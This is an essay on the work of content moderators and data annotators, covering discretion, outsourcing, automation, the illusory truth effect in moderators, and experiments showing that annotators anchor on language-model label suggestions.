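Something like the logic of care does exist at Care Opinion, a British non-profit website where patients publish stories about their treatment. Researchers from King's College London and the University of Sussex followed its moderation over time through interviews and the platform's guidelines. *What Do Content Moderators Do?* (2026) sorts the work into five practices, which King's College London's *Uncovering the highly skilled emotional work of content moderators* (2025) explains:

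- applying rules, which means checking a story against explicit guidelines;
- quantification, or giving a story a score or category, so that more experienced moderators get the most distressing ones;
- objectification, which separates the facts about the quality of care from the emotional part of the story;
- verification, which includes going back to an author whose account feels disjointed or closely resembles one submitted under another name;
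- care, which means helping an author in ways that go beyond the platform's stated remit.

Moderators manage their feelings to conform to the platform's neutral stance. They still feel empathy and distress, and the researchers argue that these feelings help moderators make sense of a story and recognise when to depart from the rules. The researchers call this "emotional discretion" in their Journal of Management Studies summary, *Emotion-less or Emotion-al?*. For example, a moderator who thinks an author's life may be at risk might break confidentiality to intervene.

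The study is good evidence that detailed rules don't necessarily stop moderators from using their own judgement. But Care Opinion has a strong social-service ethos, and its moderators can edit a story, discuss the changes with its author or withdraw it. A moderator with only 19 seconds has no time to write to anyone. An auditor might also record an act of kindness as an error because it departs from the expected decision, and a moderator whose accuracy is already close to 95% can't risk many such errors.

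Discretion of this kind also falls short of oversight, because a moderator who bends a rule helps one patient but does not change the rule. If she bends it quietly, the platform may never learn that the rule had failed.

### Who can change a rule

Meta and TikTok generally get their moderators through outsourcing firms (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2025). *Who moderates my social media?* (Ahmad, 2023) describes how such contracts divide control, based on 35 interviews in India in early 2019, including nine with moderators and six with managers at outsourcing companies. The social media company writes the rules and is responsible for training, while the outsourcing company handles wages, leave and conflicts at work. Their contract specifies how much content the workers must review and how quickly.

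When an outsourced moderator objects to a rule, her boss can't change it. The people who can change it work for another company, often on another continent, and a non-disclosure agreement forbids her to discuss the work with outsiders. Many of the moderators were in their first job and hoped it would lead to a career in technology, which gave them another reason not to complain.

Working at headquarters doesn't by itself give moderators the power to change the rules. At MegaTech, moderators could send puzzling videos to the policy team and met with it every week. One of them, whom Roberts calls Max Breen, objected repeatedly to a rule under which blackface did not count as hate speech by default. He said he had "probably ten meltdowns about that". The policy team always let him speak but never changed the rule. He still disagreed with it, but he had to comply and leave the videos up.

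The FanBase moderators had much more power. Roberts and colleagues interviewed 19 members of a team of about 40 in "trust and safety", the industry's name for work against abuse on a platform. Moderators could opt out of types of content. They could ask for a second opinion in a shared channel, and had to get one before deleting a very large chat room. After six months they chose a specialism and began a research project on it. One specialist said that "Trust and Safety at FanBase makes the rules", not the company.

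For example, the team had no settled policy when false claims that the 2020 US presidential election had been stolen were spreading in right-wing chat rooms. Moderators of every rank debated for an hour or two whether to act against individual users or whole rooms. Adrian Williams, an analyst, pointed out that most of the team was left-leaning and argued that they were overcompensating for a perceived bias against the right. They also considered whether their politics made them more emotional about the issue than they should be. The team reached no firm conclusion, and Williams thought they ended up just warning some users. But the discussion became a first attempt at a company-wide policy on misinformation. The moderators understood the purpose of the rule and helped decide what the platform would do.

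Oversight of the software appears more clearly in interviews with senior staff. Shulruff and Menking (2026), in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, spoke to 47 trust-and-safety professionals between June 2023 and July 2024, most of them managers or specialists. One recalled that in about 2014 his team could not delete Islamic State's execution videos as fast as people re-uploaded them, so it asked the company's engineers for a tool that would find every copy. Another described making sure his company's models could handle new slurs. These people watch how the software performs and can ask for changes, which is much closer to oversight than ruling on single posts.

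More than a third of the interviewees had once worked in moderation or customer service, so a moderator can reach a position like theirs, but she gains its power by leaving the moderation queue. Even at this level, many said they had a lot of responsibility and limited autonomy. Other departments saw them as a cost or an obstacle to new products, and some expected automation and outside vendors to leave less room for their own solutions.

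### The case for consistent enforcement

FanBase's growth shows why platforms want uniform decisions. When the team had about ten people, they could sit in a circle, talk for 20 minutes and leave with a common understanding. With 40 people, they needed written policies and a formal policy team. A platform with thousands of moderators can't let each of them follow her conscience, because two users who posted the same joke would get different treatment depending on which moderator reviewed it.

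Discretion can also conceal prejudice. Williams was right to ask whether politics was affecting the team's decisions. At Care Opinion, moderators rely partly on gut feeling for verification, and they may be quicker to doubt some patients than others. A clear rule that everyone follows gives users some protection against this.

Consistent enforcement doesn't protect users from the company's own preferences. If MegaTech applied its blackface rule with perfect consistency, users would still see the same racist videos whichever moderator was on duty. Breen also handled violent footage from the Arab Spring, and according to Akgul's account of the book, decisions about what to show usually had to do with US foreign policy. Users can't easily challenge such choices when the detailed rules are secret.

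The argument for consistency also depends on strict targets producing it. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that the moderators they interviewed aimed for plausible decisions more than consistent ones. Moderators chose quick cases first and left complicated ones waiting. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and de-ranking it took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it. Two platforms with identical rules could therefore treat the same post differently because their menus differ. The number of steps is a poor reason to remove a post, though sixteen interviews can't show how many posts were affected in this way.

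For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held workshops with 33 people who work on moderation in companies and civil society. The participants wanted moderation to be both consistent and sensitive to context. These aims are compatible if moderators treat posts alike when the relevant circumstances are alike. One of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees described users who shared screenshots of hate speech they had received. A rule that removes every post containing a slur is crudely consistent, but it treats the victim like the abuser. A better rule would make an exception for such screenshots, and moderators would then need enough time to recognise them.

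Facebook has created one body with the time and authority for such questions, the Oversight Board, which dates from 2020. Its members have included journalists, academics and former judges, and it can overturn decisions by moderators or the company. The Board had adopted 18 decisions by October 2021, according to the SHARE Foundation, while the Indian moderators work at a pace that would produce 18 decisions in less than six minutes.

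### How much software now decides

Software usually does much of the preliminary sorting and carries out some steps automatically, while people handle unclear or particularly sensitive cases, according to Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn's *Inside content moderation* (October 2025). No single percentage captures this division, because the result depends on what is counted. For example, software might remove 9,000 posts by itself and send 1,000 doubtful ones to moderators, who remove 500. The platform could then truthfully report that software made about 95% of the removals, although people decided every doubtful case. That figure also doesn't show how many of the 9,000 removals were mistakes.

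Shulruff and Menking report that companies increasingly use automation to moderate content, respond to users' reports and find abusive accounts. But Blackwell notes that in January 2025 Meta announced it would significantly reduce automated detection and demotion of posts, citing free expression. How much a company automates depends on what it wants to remove as well as on what software can recognise.

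Ahmad's interviewees said that software caught extreme content, such as child sexual abuse, before it entered their queues. At FanBase, however, a specialist team handled such material, and Stenzel and colleagues say that the cases left for people are often the most complex and distressing.

Shulruff and Menking also argue that software quickly reaches its limits when the meaning of a post depends on context. Their example is the "OK" hand gesture, which expresses approval in the United States and is offensive in Brazil. Models have improved a great deal since the interviews ended in 2024, and a model can learn what a gesture means in Brazil. But somebody still has to decide whether the platform should allow it, however good the software gets. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires most online platforms to have qualified staff supervise decisions on users' complaints, and does not allow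 them to rely on automation alone.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism describes moderators' jobs as at risk from technology and easy to move between countries. GIZ's *Engineered Precarities* (2026) finds that algorithmic management, in which software directs and assesses staff, makes their position still less secure. Software may therefore assess moderators while they check other software.

As software takes over the easy decisions, audits of moderators become harder to interpret. An audit target of 95% is reasonable for a queue that is mostly spam, but in a queue of ambiguous jokes and disputed political claims, it mainly rewards moderators for predicting what the auditor will decide, much as test questions can reward annotators for predicting the expected answer.

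## Experiments on what the work does to workers' beliefs and skills

A moderator who predicts what the auditor will decide has adapted to her job, but her own opinions may not have changed. The boldest claim about shaping is that the work also changes people outside the task. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 article in The Verge in which former moderators said that the posts they reviewed had gradually made them doubt aspects of the Holocaust or disbelieve that 9/11 was a terrorist attack.

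Many people come to believe conspiracy theories without working as moderators, and nobody knows what these workers would have believed in another job. An experiment can more reliably answer the narrower question of whether seeing a false claim makes a moderator more likely to believe it.

### Why repeated claims seem truer

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In the first demonstration, by Lynn Hasher and colleagues, volunteers rated trivia statements over several sessions, with some statements repeated and others shown only once. According to *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, the repeated statements got higher ratings whether or not they were true. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, quote one of the false statements: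 "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials." The capybara is actually a rodent. Repetition can even make a claim seem truer when it contradicts what people already know, as with the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal.

The most common explanation is fluency, the ease with which people process something. A sentence is easier to process the second time. Ease and truth often go together in everyday life, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth, and they still do so when the ease comes only from repetition. A newer, compatible explanation is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the ideas in a statement, which makes the statement seem more coherent.

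This would shape moderators in an odd way, by making them more inclined to believe the claims that the platform pays them to remove instead of teaching them to judge as the platform wants.

### The first experiment at TaskUs

Lin and colleagues worked with TaskUs, an outsourcing company that moderates content for large technology firms. In their first experiment, 199 of its moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, took part during a shift. The material was 48 headlines about Covid-19. Half were true and came from mainstream news outlets, and half were false and came from fact-checking sites. The experiment had three steps:

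1. Each moderator saw 16 of the headlines, eight true and eight false, and rated how interesting they were.
2. The moderators filled in questionnaires, partly as a distraction.
3. They rated the accuracy of all 48 headlines on a scale from 1 (definitely inaccurate) to 6 (definitely accurate).

The researchers chose each moderator's 16 headlines at random, so a headline familiar to one person was new to another. The headlines themselves therefore can't explain the difference between the two sets of ratings.

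On average, moderators rated the familiar headlines 0.10 points higher than the new ones. If any rating above the middle of the scale counts as "true", they judged 48.5% of the familiar headlines true and 45.3% of the new ones. That is a difference of 3.2 percentage points, or about half a headline in 16. News accounts reported the relative increase, which is about 7% (48.5 / 45.3 ≈ 1.07). Moderators also rated true headlines 0.66 points higher than false ones, a difference more than six times as large as the one between familiar and new headlines.

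The paper's abstract describes the 7.1% as an increase in belief after exposure to false claims, but the figure also covers true headlines. Repetition raised the ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts. The moderators became slightly more inclined to believe headlines they had already seen, but it isn't clear that they became worse at telling true ones from false ones.

Although small, this is better evidence of a shift in judgement than the interviews with annotators in Sofia or Buenos Aires. Compliance is an unlikely explanation, because nobody had told the moderators to believe the familiar headlines and each person's headlines were chosen at random.

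### Asking about accuracy first

The next experiments tested a remedy. Lin and colleagues randomly assigned participants to rate either how interesting the first 16 headlines were, as before, or how accurate they were. Everyone then rated all 48 headlines for accuracy. The researchers tried this first with members of the public in India and the Philippines, then with TaskUs moderators who had not taken part in the first experiment.

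The table shows the effect of repetition on accuracy ratings, in points on the six-point scale. The first row covers true and false headlines together, and the other rows cover only false headlines.

| Participants | Number | Effect after rating interest | Effect after rating accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaskUs moderators, first experiment | 199 | +0.10 | Not tested |
| Public in India | 997 | +0.11 | −0.03 |
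| Public in the Philippines | 1,184 | +0.12 | −0.05 |
| TaskUs moderators, second experiment | 239 | +0.09 | About −0.06 |

In all three tests, asking about accuracy first removed the advantage of repeated falsehoods. The evidence is strongest in the two large samples. Among moderators, the estimated benefit of the accuracy question was 0.15 points, with a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.28, so this experiment alone is not enough to establish that the effect disappeared completely. Another 50 moderators dropped out of the second experiment, and the survey software did not record which group they were in. Lin and colleagues found similar results after adjusting for differences between the groups, which makes it less likely that the dropouts explain the benefit.

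*The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* offers one explanation for the remedy. People who judge a statement's accuracy may store it in memory with a "true" or "false" tag, which they can use when they meet it again. Some may just remember their first rating and repeat it. In that case, asking about accuracy would help people stick to their earlier judgement, whether it was right or wrong.

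Meta and Google funded the research. Four of the eight authors worked for TaskUs and one for Google. These companies have an interest in a cheap remedy such as an extra question, and TaskUs' *The Hidden Impact of Misinformation on Moderators* describes the remedy as "the good news". But the researchers registered their plans in advance and published their data and code, and the main finding is unflattering to a company that sells moderation.

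### What a short experiment can say about years of work

The effect itself is well established. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They measured the effect as Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (average rating of repeated statements − average rating of new statements) / standard deviation of the ratings

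After a correction for signs of publication bias, g was 0.37. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of a repeated statement would be higher than a random rating of a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. For headlines, g was only 0.17, which corresponds to about 55%. Lin and colleagues report points on a scale instead of g, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but one would expect a modest effect for headlines. Their samples also add evidence from Asia, where only one of the 99 articles in the meta-analysis reported doing research.

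The meta-analysis also supports asking about accuracy. When participants had first judged whether statements were true, g was 0.10, compared with 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task such as rating interest. But Ye and colleagues add that this protection seems to wear off after about two days. Lin and colleagues, who tested the accuracy question within a single session, recommend asking moderators about accuracy from time to time. This may be sensible, but they did not test how often a company would need to ask.

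Their experiments also provide little evidence about how long the added belief lasts. The best evidence comes from research on trivia statements. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) tested 567 people immediately after they had read a set of statements, then a day, a week and a month later. Repeated statements still seemed truer after a month, although the effect had shrunk. Reading a statement once can therefore make it seem truer for longer than a working day, at least when people had no prior opinion about it.

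Moderators may see the same conspiracy theory hundreds of times. Hassan and Barber showed people trivia up to 27 times in one session and asked about its truth a week later. Belief kept rising with repetition, but by less and less, roughly following the logarithm of the number of earlier viewings plus one. On such a curve, the first viewing adds as much belief as the next two together, or the four after that. If the first viewing adds 0.1 points, 27 viewings add about 0.5 and 1,000 would add about 1. The last figure is far outside the range Hassan and Barber tested, and their statements were all true, but it shows how a tiny effect could become noticeable over a career.

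Repeated exposure might not have this effect on moderators, because they don't normally rate how interesting posts are. Someone who enforces a policy on false medical claims has to consider whether a claim is false, which may protect her in the same way as the accuracy question. In the meta-analysis, clear signs that a statement was false, such as feedback or an unreliable source, reversed the effect on average, so that people believed repeated statements less than new ones. A moderator who checks posts for nudity or slurs doesn't have the same reason to consider whether they are true. The work's effect on beliefs may therefore depend heavily on which rule a moderator enforces.

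To find out, researchers could ask new moderators whether they believe a range of claims before their first shift and again several months later. If the employer assigned people to queues at random, the researchers could compare those who moderated election conspiracies with those who moderated spam. Without such a study, the ex-moderators' stories remain plausible but unproven. Lin and colleagues suggest that growing belief in false claims could eventually make moderators worse at flagging them and so damage the data used to train software, but they did not test this either.

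### Learning by annotating

Work can also change people for the better. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 people in Poland who labelled AI-generated conversations in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Ten were experts in psychology or communication, and the other 15 were teachers, parents and adolescents. The annotators looked for 20 influence techniques, such as flattery, and described the influencer's intentions, the target's reaction and the possible consequences of giving in.

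Each annotator labelled 30 conversations in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch. The five annotators in each expert or non-expert group worked on different conversations, so the researchers had 150 conversations labelled at both the beginning and the end.

By the end, the annotators rated their own competence 0.57 standard deviations higher and their confidence 0.39 higher. They also took 5.9 minutes per text instead of 6.6, although they had read these texts before. But they reported a heavier workload and were less satisfied with their performance. Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that people who learn more about a subject become more aware of their own mistakes.

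Feeling competent is not the same as being competent, so the researchers also looked at the labels. Here the experts improved more than the others:

| Measure | Experts, first and second round | Non-experts, first and second round |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences listed per text | 2.28 → 3.27 | 2.45 → 2.51 |
| Intentions listed per text | 1.49 → 1.91 | 1.69 → 1.62 |
| Agreement on techniques (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.383 → 0.405 | 0.290 → 0.286 |

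The changes in agreement are too small to support strong conclusions, and the increase across all annotators was not statistically significant. The experts' fuller answers are stronger evidence. Second-round answers tended to be broader and more detailed in every group, most clearly among the experts. A language model classified the differences without knowing which round each answer came from, and experts checked its classifications. Prior knowledge seems to have helped people learn from the examples.

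As a further test, Markiewicz and colleagues gave a language model 30 labelled conversations as examples and asked it to label the main set. They scored its answers by Jaccard similarity, the number of techniques that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The model scored 0.521 with first-round examples and 0.536 with second-round ones. This small gain may show only that the later labels were more consistent with the main set, not that they were more accurate. Between the two rounds, the researchers held a session to answer questions about the task, and the same annotators labelled the main set after it.

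The study had no independent answer key, so it can't show whether the annotators learned to recognise manipulation or to apply the researchers' scheme. The annotators did change their minds. On average, only 65% of the labels for a given technique stayed the same from one round to the next. In 15 cases, annotators replaced the broad category "liking" with the more specific "labeling". Markiewicz and colleagues see this as refinement. A critic could call it a shift in judgement towards the requester's categories, and both descriptions could be right. A medical student who learns to see a fracture on an X-ray is also adopting her teachers' categories, but doctors can check those categories against what happens to patients.

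All five annotators interviewed after the project said they had become better at explaining manipulation to others. Some had discussed the techniques with their children or peers, and some reported spotting manipulation in everyday conversation. These habits would be a welcome change if they last. A stronger test would compare how well former annotators and similar people who had never done the work detect manipulation in unfamiliar conversations where the researchers know the speakers' real intentions.

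Practice can also make annotators less careful. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found signs of fatigue in a project with three annotators. The average run of identical labels rose from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, most consistently for two of the three. Agreement fell most steeply in the batches where very long runs became more common. Together, the long runs and falling agreement suggest that some labels had become automatic, although long runs can also occur by chance or because neighbouring texts are similar. The Polish annotators knew what their work was for and wrote out their reasoning, which may have helped them learn from it.

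### Harm to health

Illness is a different kind of lasting change from a new belief, and a moderator may have either without the other. One who has nightmares, for example, may still judge posts as she did before. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators, mainly targeting contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. On questionnaires, 25.9% scored above the threshold for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 48.5% above the threshold for depression. In a smaller American sample, trained interviewers compared 19 moderators with 26 data labellers and technical-support workers. Five of the moderators had passed the PTSD threshold on the questionnaire, but only one met the criteria for current PTSD in the interview. Three moderators had a current mood disorder, compared with none of the other workers. Gauthier and colleagues say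 that their results do not establish that moderation caused these problems. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) studied TaskUs's resilience training by following 311 moderators. It found no significant rise in secondary traumatic stress, which comes from exposure to other people's trauma, and a small rise in burnout. But all the researchers worked for TaskUs, and there was no control group. Only 131 moderators remained in the data at the last stage, so the study may also have missed people who left because the work had made them ill.

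## Annotators who review labels suggested by a language model

In half an hour, researchers can measure how a model's suggestions affect annotators' labels by showing the suggestions to some annotators and not to others, then comparing the results. Measuring how moderation affects people's beliefs would take months.

Such experiments matter because in many projects a language model now labels the items first and people check its work, an arrangement called pre-annotation. Formally, this makes the annotators overseers of a kind, since they see the model's output, can reject any part of it and make the final decision on every label.

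### An experiment with 410 annotators

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how people use this power. They recruited 410 annotators through Prolific and collected more than 7,000 annotations of quotes from two sets of recorded community conversations. In New York in 2022, residents had talked about Covid-19, vaccines and the help they had found during the pandemic. The Boston conversations, held in 2021 before a mayoral election, were about problems in marginalised communities. Annotators could give each quote several labels or none, choosing from 20 themes for New York and 41 for Boston.

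The researchers took 200 quotes from each set and sought five annotators for every quote. A label counted if at least three of the five chose it. For the New York quotes there were four groups:

- The control group saw no suggestions.
- The second group saw a list of GPT-4's labels under the heading "Suggested tags".
- The third group saw the same list, but the heading said that the tags came from AI.
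- The fourth group saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted among the answer options.

Schroeder and colleagues also repeated the plain list with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, a model anyone can download, and tried GPT-4's suggestions on the Boston quotes.

Their main measure was overlap, the share of the model's labels that the annotators also chose. The table shows this overlap for the New York quotes, first for labels that at least three annotators chose and then for stricter thresholds.

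| Suggestions shown | At least 3 of 5 | At least 4 of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with GPT-4's labels) | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| GPT-4's labels, in three formats | 81–87% | 56–65% | 28–38% |
| Llama's labels, as a plain list | 65% | 53% | 30% |

People who had seen GPT-4's labels endorsed more than four-fifths of them, while people who worked alone endorsed fewer than half. Mentioning AI in the heading did not make people less likely to endorse the labels they saw. Highlighting had the clearest effect on unanimity. All five annotators agreed with 38% of the suggestions in the highlighting group, compared with 8% in the control group.

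The suggestions did not make the work faster. Annotators in the control group spent an average of 54 seconds on a quote, and those who saw GPT-4's suggestions spent between 66 and 79. Some of the extra time was probably spent on an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were, so the experiment can't rule out that the suggestions saved a little time. Annotators with suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task.

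Annotators who saw suggested labels failed comprehension checks about as often as the control group, with an overall failure rate of 11.6% and no significant difference between conditions. This is only partly reassuring, because for the New York checks Schroeder and colleagues had picked items on which 13 or 14 of 15 earlier annotators agreed. Such items can identify an annotator who has stopped reading, but not one who reads carefully and then follows a plausible suggestion on a difficult quote.

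One of the sample screens contains such a suggestion. A speaker praises an organisation called Phipps for its activities for children and adds, "You come, you get jobs". The suggested label is "Employers", which the codebook reserves for employers as a factor in health decisions. The quote mentions jobs but no health decision. An annotator who starts from the label can easily see why it was suggested, but might never have thought of it from the quote alone.

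Small nudges of this kind can change a study's findings. When annotators worked alone, a majority applied the theme "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 New York quotes, making it the rarest of the three personal motives for health decisions. When they could see GPT-4's list, a majority applied it to 19, the same number as "Getting back to normal". A health department reading the second set of labels might conclude that residents wanted more statistics about vaccines.

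Unlike the fieldwork in Sofia and Buenos Aires, this experiment had a control group, so it can show how people would have labelled the quotes without suggestions. The suggestions clearly changed the labels. It is harder to say whether they changed how annotators read the quotes. The longer times and higher confidence suggest that many annotators were persuaded and weren't just clicking through, but people can also feel confident because a suggestion has spared them a hard decision. Schroeder and colleagues could have tested this by giving the same annotators new quotes without suggestions. If those annotators had still applied "Basing decisions on data" more often than the control group, it would have shown that their judgement had shifted.

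### How a model's score can rise when the model stays the same

Developers often test a model against labels that people have reviewed. If those people were reviewing the same model's suggestions, the model scores higher than it should. Schroeder and colleagues measured this inflation using the F1 score, a common measure of how well two sets of labels match.

F1 combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are in the ground truth. Recall is the share of the ground-truth labels that the model found. A model could get perfect recall by applying every label to every quote, or high precision by labelling only the most obvious quote, so F1 is high only when both fractions are:

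F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when its answers were scored against the control group's majority labels, and 0.79 when the same answers were scored against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions as a plain list.

An invented example with similar numbers shows how this happens. Suppose GPT-4 applies a label to 30 quotes. The control group's majority also applies it to 30 quotes, but only 14 are the same. Precision and recall are then both 14/30, so F1 is 0.47. A new group sees the suggestions, accepts 24 of the 30 and adds the label to 7 other quotes, for a total of 31. Precision is now 24/30 = 0.80, recall is 24/31 = 0.77, and F1 is 0.79.

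Ten of GPT-4's labels that would have counted as mistakes now count as correct. It is also counted as missing only 7 quotes instead of 16, because people who are given a list of suggestions add fewer labels of their own. If annotators accepted every suggestion and added nothing, any model would get a perfect score.

Llama's average also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79, when the researchers tested it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The increase was largest where people and the model had originally disagreed most. For "Health Education & Support", GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. For "Discussion of post-pandemic future", where it already matched the control group well, its score stayed at 0.81.

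Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that testing a model on labels it has influenced is bad practice by ordinary standards. They worry that developers will do it anyway, because a dataset described as "reviewed by humans" sounds independent of the model. Measuring agreement between annotators with kappa doesn't reveal the problem and may hide it, because annotators who follow the same suggestion agree with each other more.

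### Anchoring and automation bias

Two tendencies described by psychologists, anchoring and automation bias, could produce these results. Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first information one receives. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number pulls people's later estimates towards it. Automation bias is over-reliance on machines, which overseers are meant to stay aware of under the EU's AI Act. It can lead people to accept a wrong suggestion, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

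Anchoring and automation bias overlap, but they have different remedies. Anchoring comes from the order in which people learn things, so it could also occur with a colleague's suggestion. Automation bias depends on what people believe about the machine. Annotators' labels matched the suggestions about as often with the word "AI" as without it, which fits anchoring slightly better, although annotators may have guessed where the suggestions came from when the word was missing.

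Anchoring also affects people who invent their own categories. Schroeder and colleagues cite *The LLM Effect*, a 2024 study by Choi and colleagues in which analysts listed the topics in a set of texts. Those who had seen a model's list produced different lists from those who had not. If a project lets annotators name the labels to give them more say, showing them a model's draft can narrow what they think of.

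Schroeder and colleagues concede that crowd workers paid by the task may be unusually easy to influence, but specialists can be influenced too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes radiologists who read mammograms with a supposed AI system. The system's first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On images with a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

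In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a real model that made real errors. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with the model's estimates on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images had a time limit.

Anchoring can be measured on such a scale as the weight of advice:

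weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight an expert gives an AI's advice can be measured by how far she moves from her first estimate toward the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between them. If a pathologist first says 20%, the AI says 40% and she settles on 30%, the weight is 10/20 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the AI, and 1 means she adopted its answer. Rosbach and colleagues used a statistical model based on this idea and found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own earlier one, and that the AI's influence grew under time pressure.

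In about 7% of the assisted estimates, the expert moved from the correct side of a clinically important 25% threshold to the wrong side, where the model's estimate also fell. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Overall, the experts' estimates still became more accurate with the model's help.

The 7% may overstate the model's harmful influence. People who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, give somewhat different answers, and some would have crossed the threshold without any advice. A second round without the model would have shown how many. A weight near 0.5 is also not necessarily a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues note that giving half the weight to independent, well-meant advice is generally rational, and that people usually give advice only about 30%.

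### When the suggestion is right

One could reply to Schroeder and colleagues that if the model is right, annotators should follow it, and the higher overlap is an improvement. The control group's labels weren't an established truth either. In a preliminary test, annotators showed only low or medium agreement about the New York and Boston themes. GPT-4 and Llama matched each other better (an average F1 of 0.62) than either matched the control group. The models may have labelled the quotes more accurately than hurried crowd workers did, or they may have misinterpreted the labels in the same way.

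The reply has become stronger since the experiment, which used a 2023 version of GPT-4. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared people with much newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts for each task. Thirteen models, 165 crowd workers and the three researchers labelled the texts using the same instructions.

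The recent models agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Crowd workers agreed with the researchers considerably less often. The models also tended to disagree with each other on the texts that divided the people, and a clearer codebook raised agreement among people and models alike. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when a model and a careful person differ, nobody should assume the model is wrong.

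GPT-5.5 helped to write the instructions, which may have favoured the models. The researchers partly checked this by using the original, more detailed codebooks from three papers, and their main findings held. All three human coders were doctoral students with similar training, and they might have agreed less with people from other backgrounds. Answering a yes-or-no question about a political text is also simpler than choosing among 20 overlapping themes.

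For their survey of annotation practices, Kunilovskaya and colleagues compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with people at extracting details from research papers. The model's answers matched those of individual annotators 74.8% of the time, and annotators matched each other 79.2% of the time, but after correction for chance the model's agreement was slightly higher (0.602 against 0.585). In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), three psychology experts examined 101 texts on which GPT-4's labels differed from the existing human ones. Without knowing which labels came from the model, each expert chose GPT-4's about as often as the human ones. Agreement among the experts was also poor, so the comparison couldn't establish which labels were better.

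A crowd worker who accepts a current model's suggestion may often end up with a better label than she would have chosen alone. But reviewers improve on the model's labels only if they are more likely to reject a wrong suggestion than a right one, and by a large enough margin. If they accept suggestions whether or not they are right, the requester pays extra for labels that are no more accurate than the model's.

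As models improve, the rate at which reviewers catch errors must exceed the rate at which they change correct labels by a wider margin for review to help. Suppose, with hypothetical rates, that a model labels 10,000 items and gets 95% right, leaving 500 errors. Reviewers correct a fifth of the errors, so 400 remain, but they also wrongly change 2% of the 9,500 correct labels, adding 190 errors. The reviewed dataset has 590 errors, more than the model made by itself. If the model had been right only 70% of the time, the same reviewers would have reduced 3,000 errors to 2,540. A review step that was useful with an older model can therefore become harmful with a better one.

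The reply is weakest where there is no single right answer. If people read a quote about vaccines in several ways, a model's suggestion replaces those readings with one. The hate-speech experiments showed that a requester sometimes wants to know about those differences.

### Which errors reviewers catch

The best way to study how well people tell right suggestions from wrong ones is to use a task with known answers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure "according to the AI", but the researchers had written these suggestions by hand to control the errors. The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the annotators and all wrong for the rest. Beck and colleagues based the scores on the other seven, four of which were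 wrong.

Average accuracy was about 67%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who rejected every suggestion without looking would have scored 4/7, or 57%. Success depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Error in the suggestion | Share of annotators who caught it |
|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented number | 82% |
| Right number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Number that broke one of the task's definitions | 31% |

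Annotators were good at spotting figures that did not match the table, but poor at spotting figures that matched it and did not meet the definition, even though the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. Language models now rarely miscopy numbers, so the errors left for reviewers are likely to be failures to meet the definition.

Beck and colleagues also tested three features of the job. Half of the annotators had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer. They let more wrong figures through but also changed fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who only had to click "incorrect", and the fuller statistical analysis found no difference. Neither an early run of correct or incorrect suggestions nor a bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of annotators had a lasting effect. The bonus result suggests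 that many mistakes came from the difficulty of the task rather than laziness.

The annotators' attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 of them had answered a survey about these attitudes a week earlier, and the sceptics were more accurate because they missed fewer errors. The researchers did not assign these attitudes, so the sceptics may have shared some other trait that made them better at checking. All the groups saw suggestions, so the experiment didn't measure how people would have done with the tables alone.

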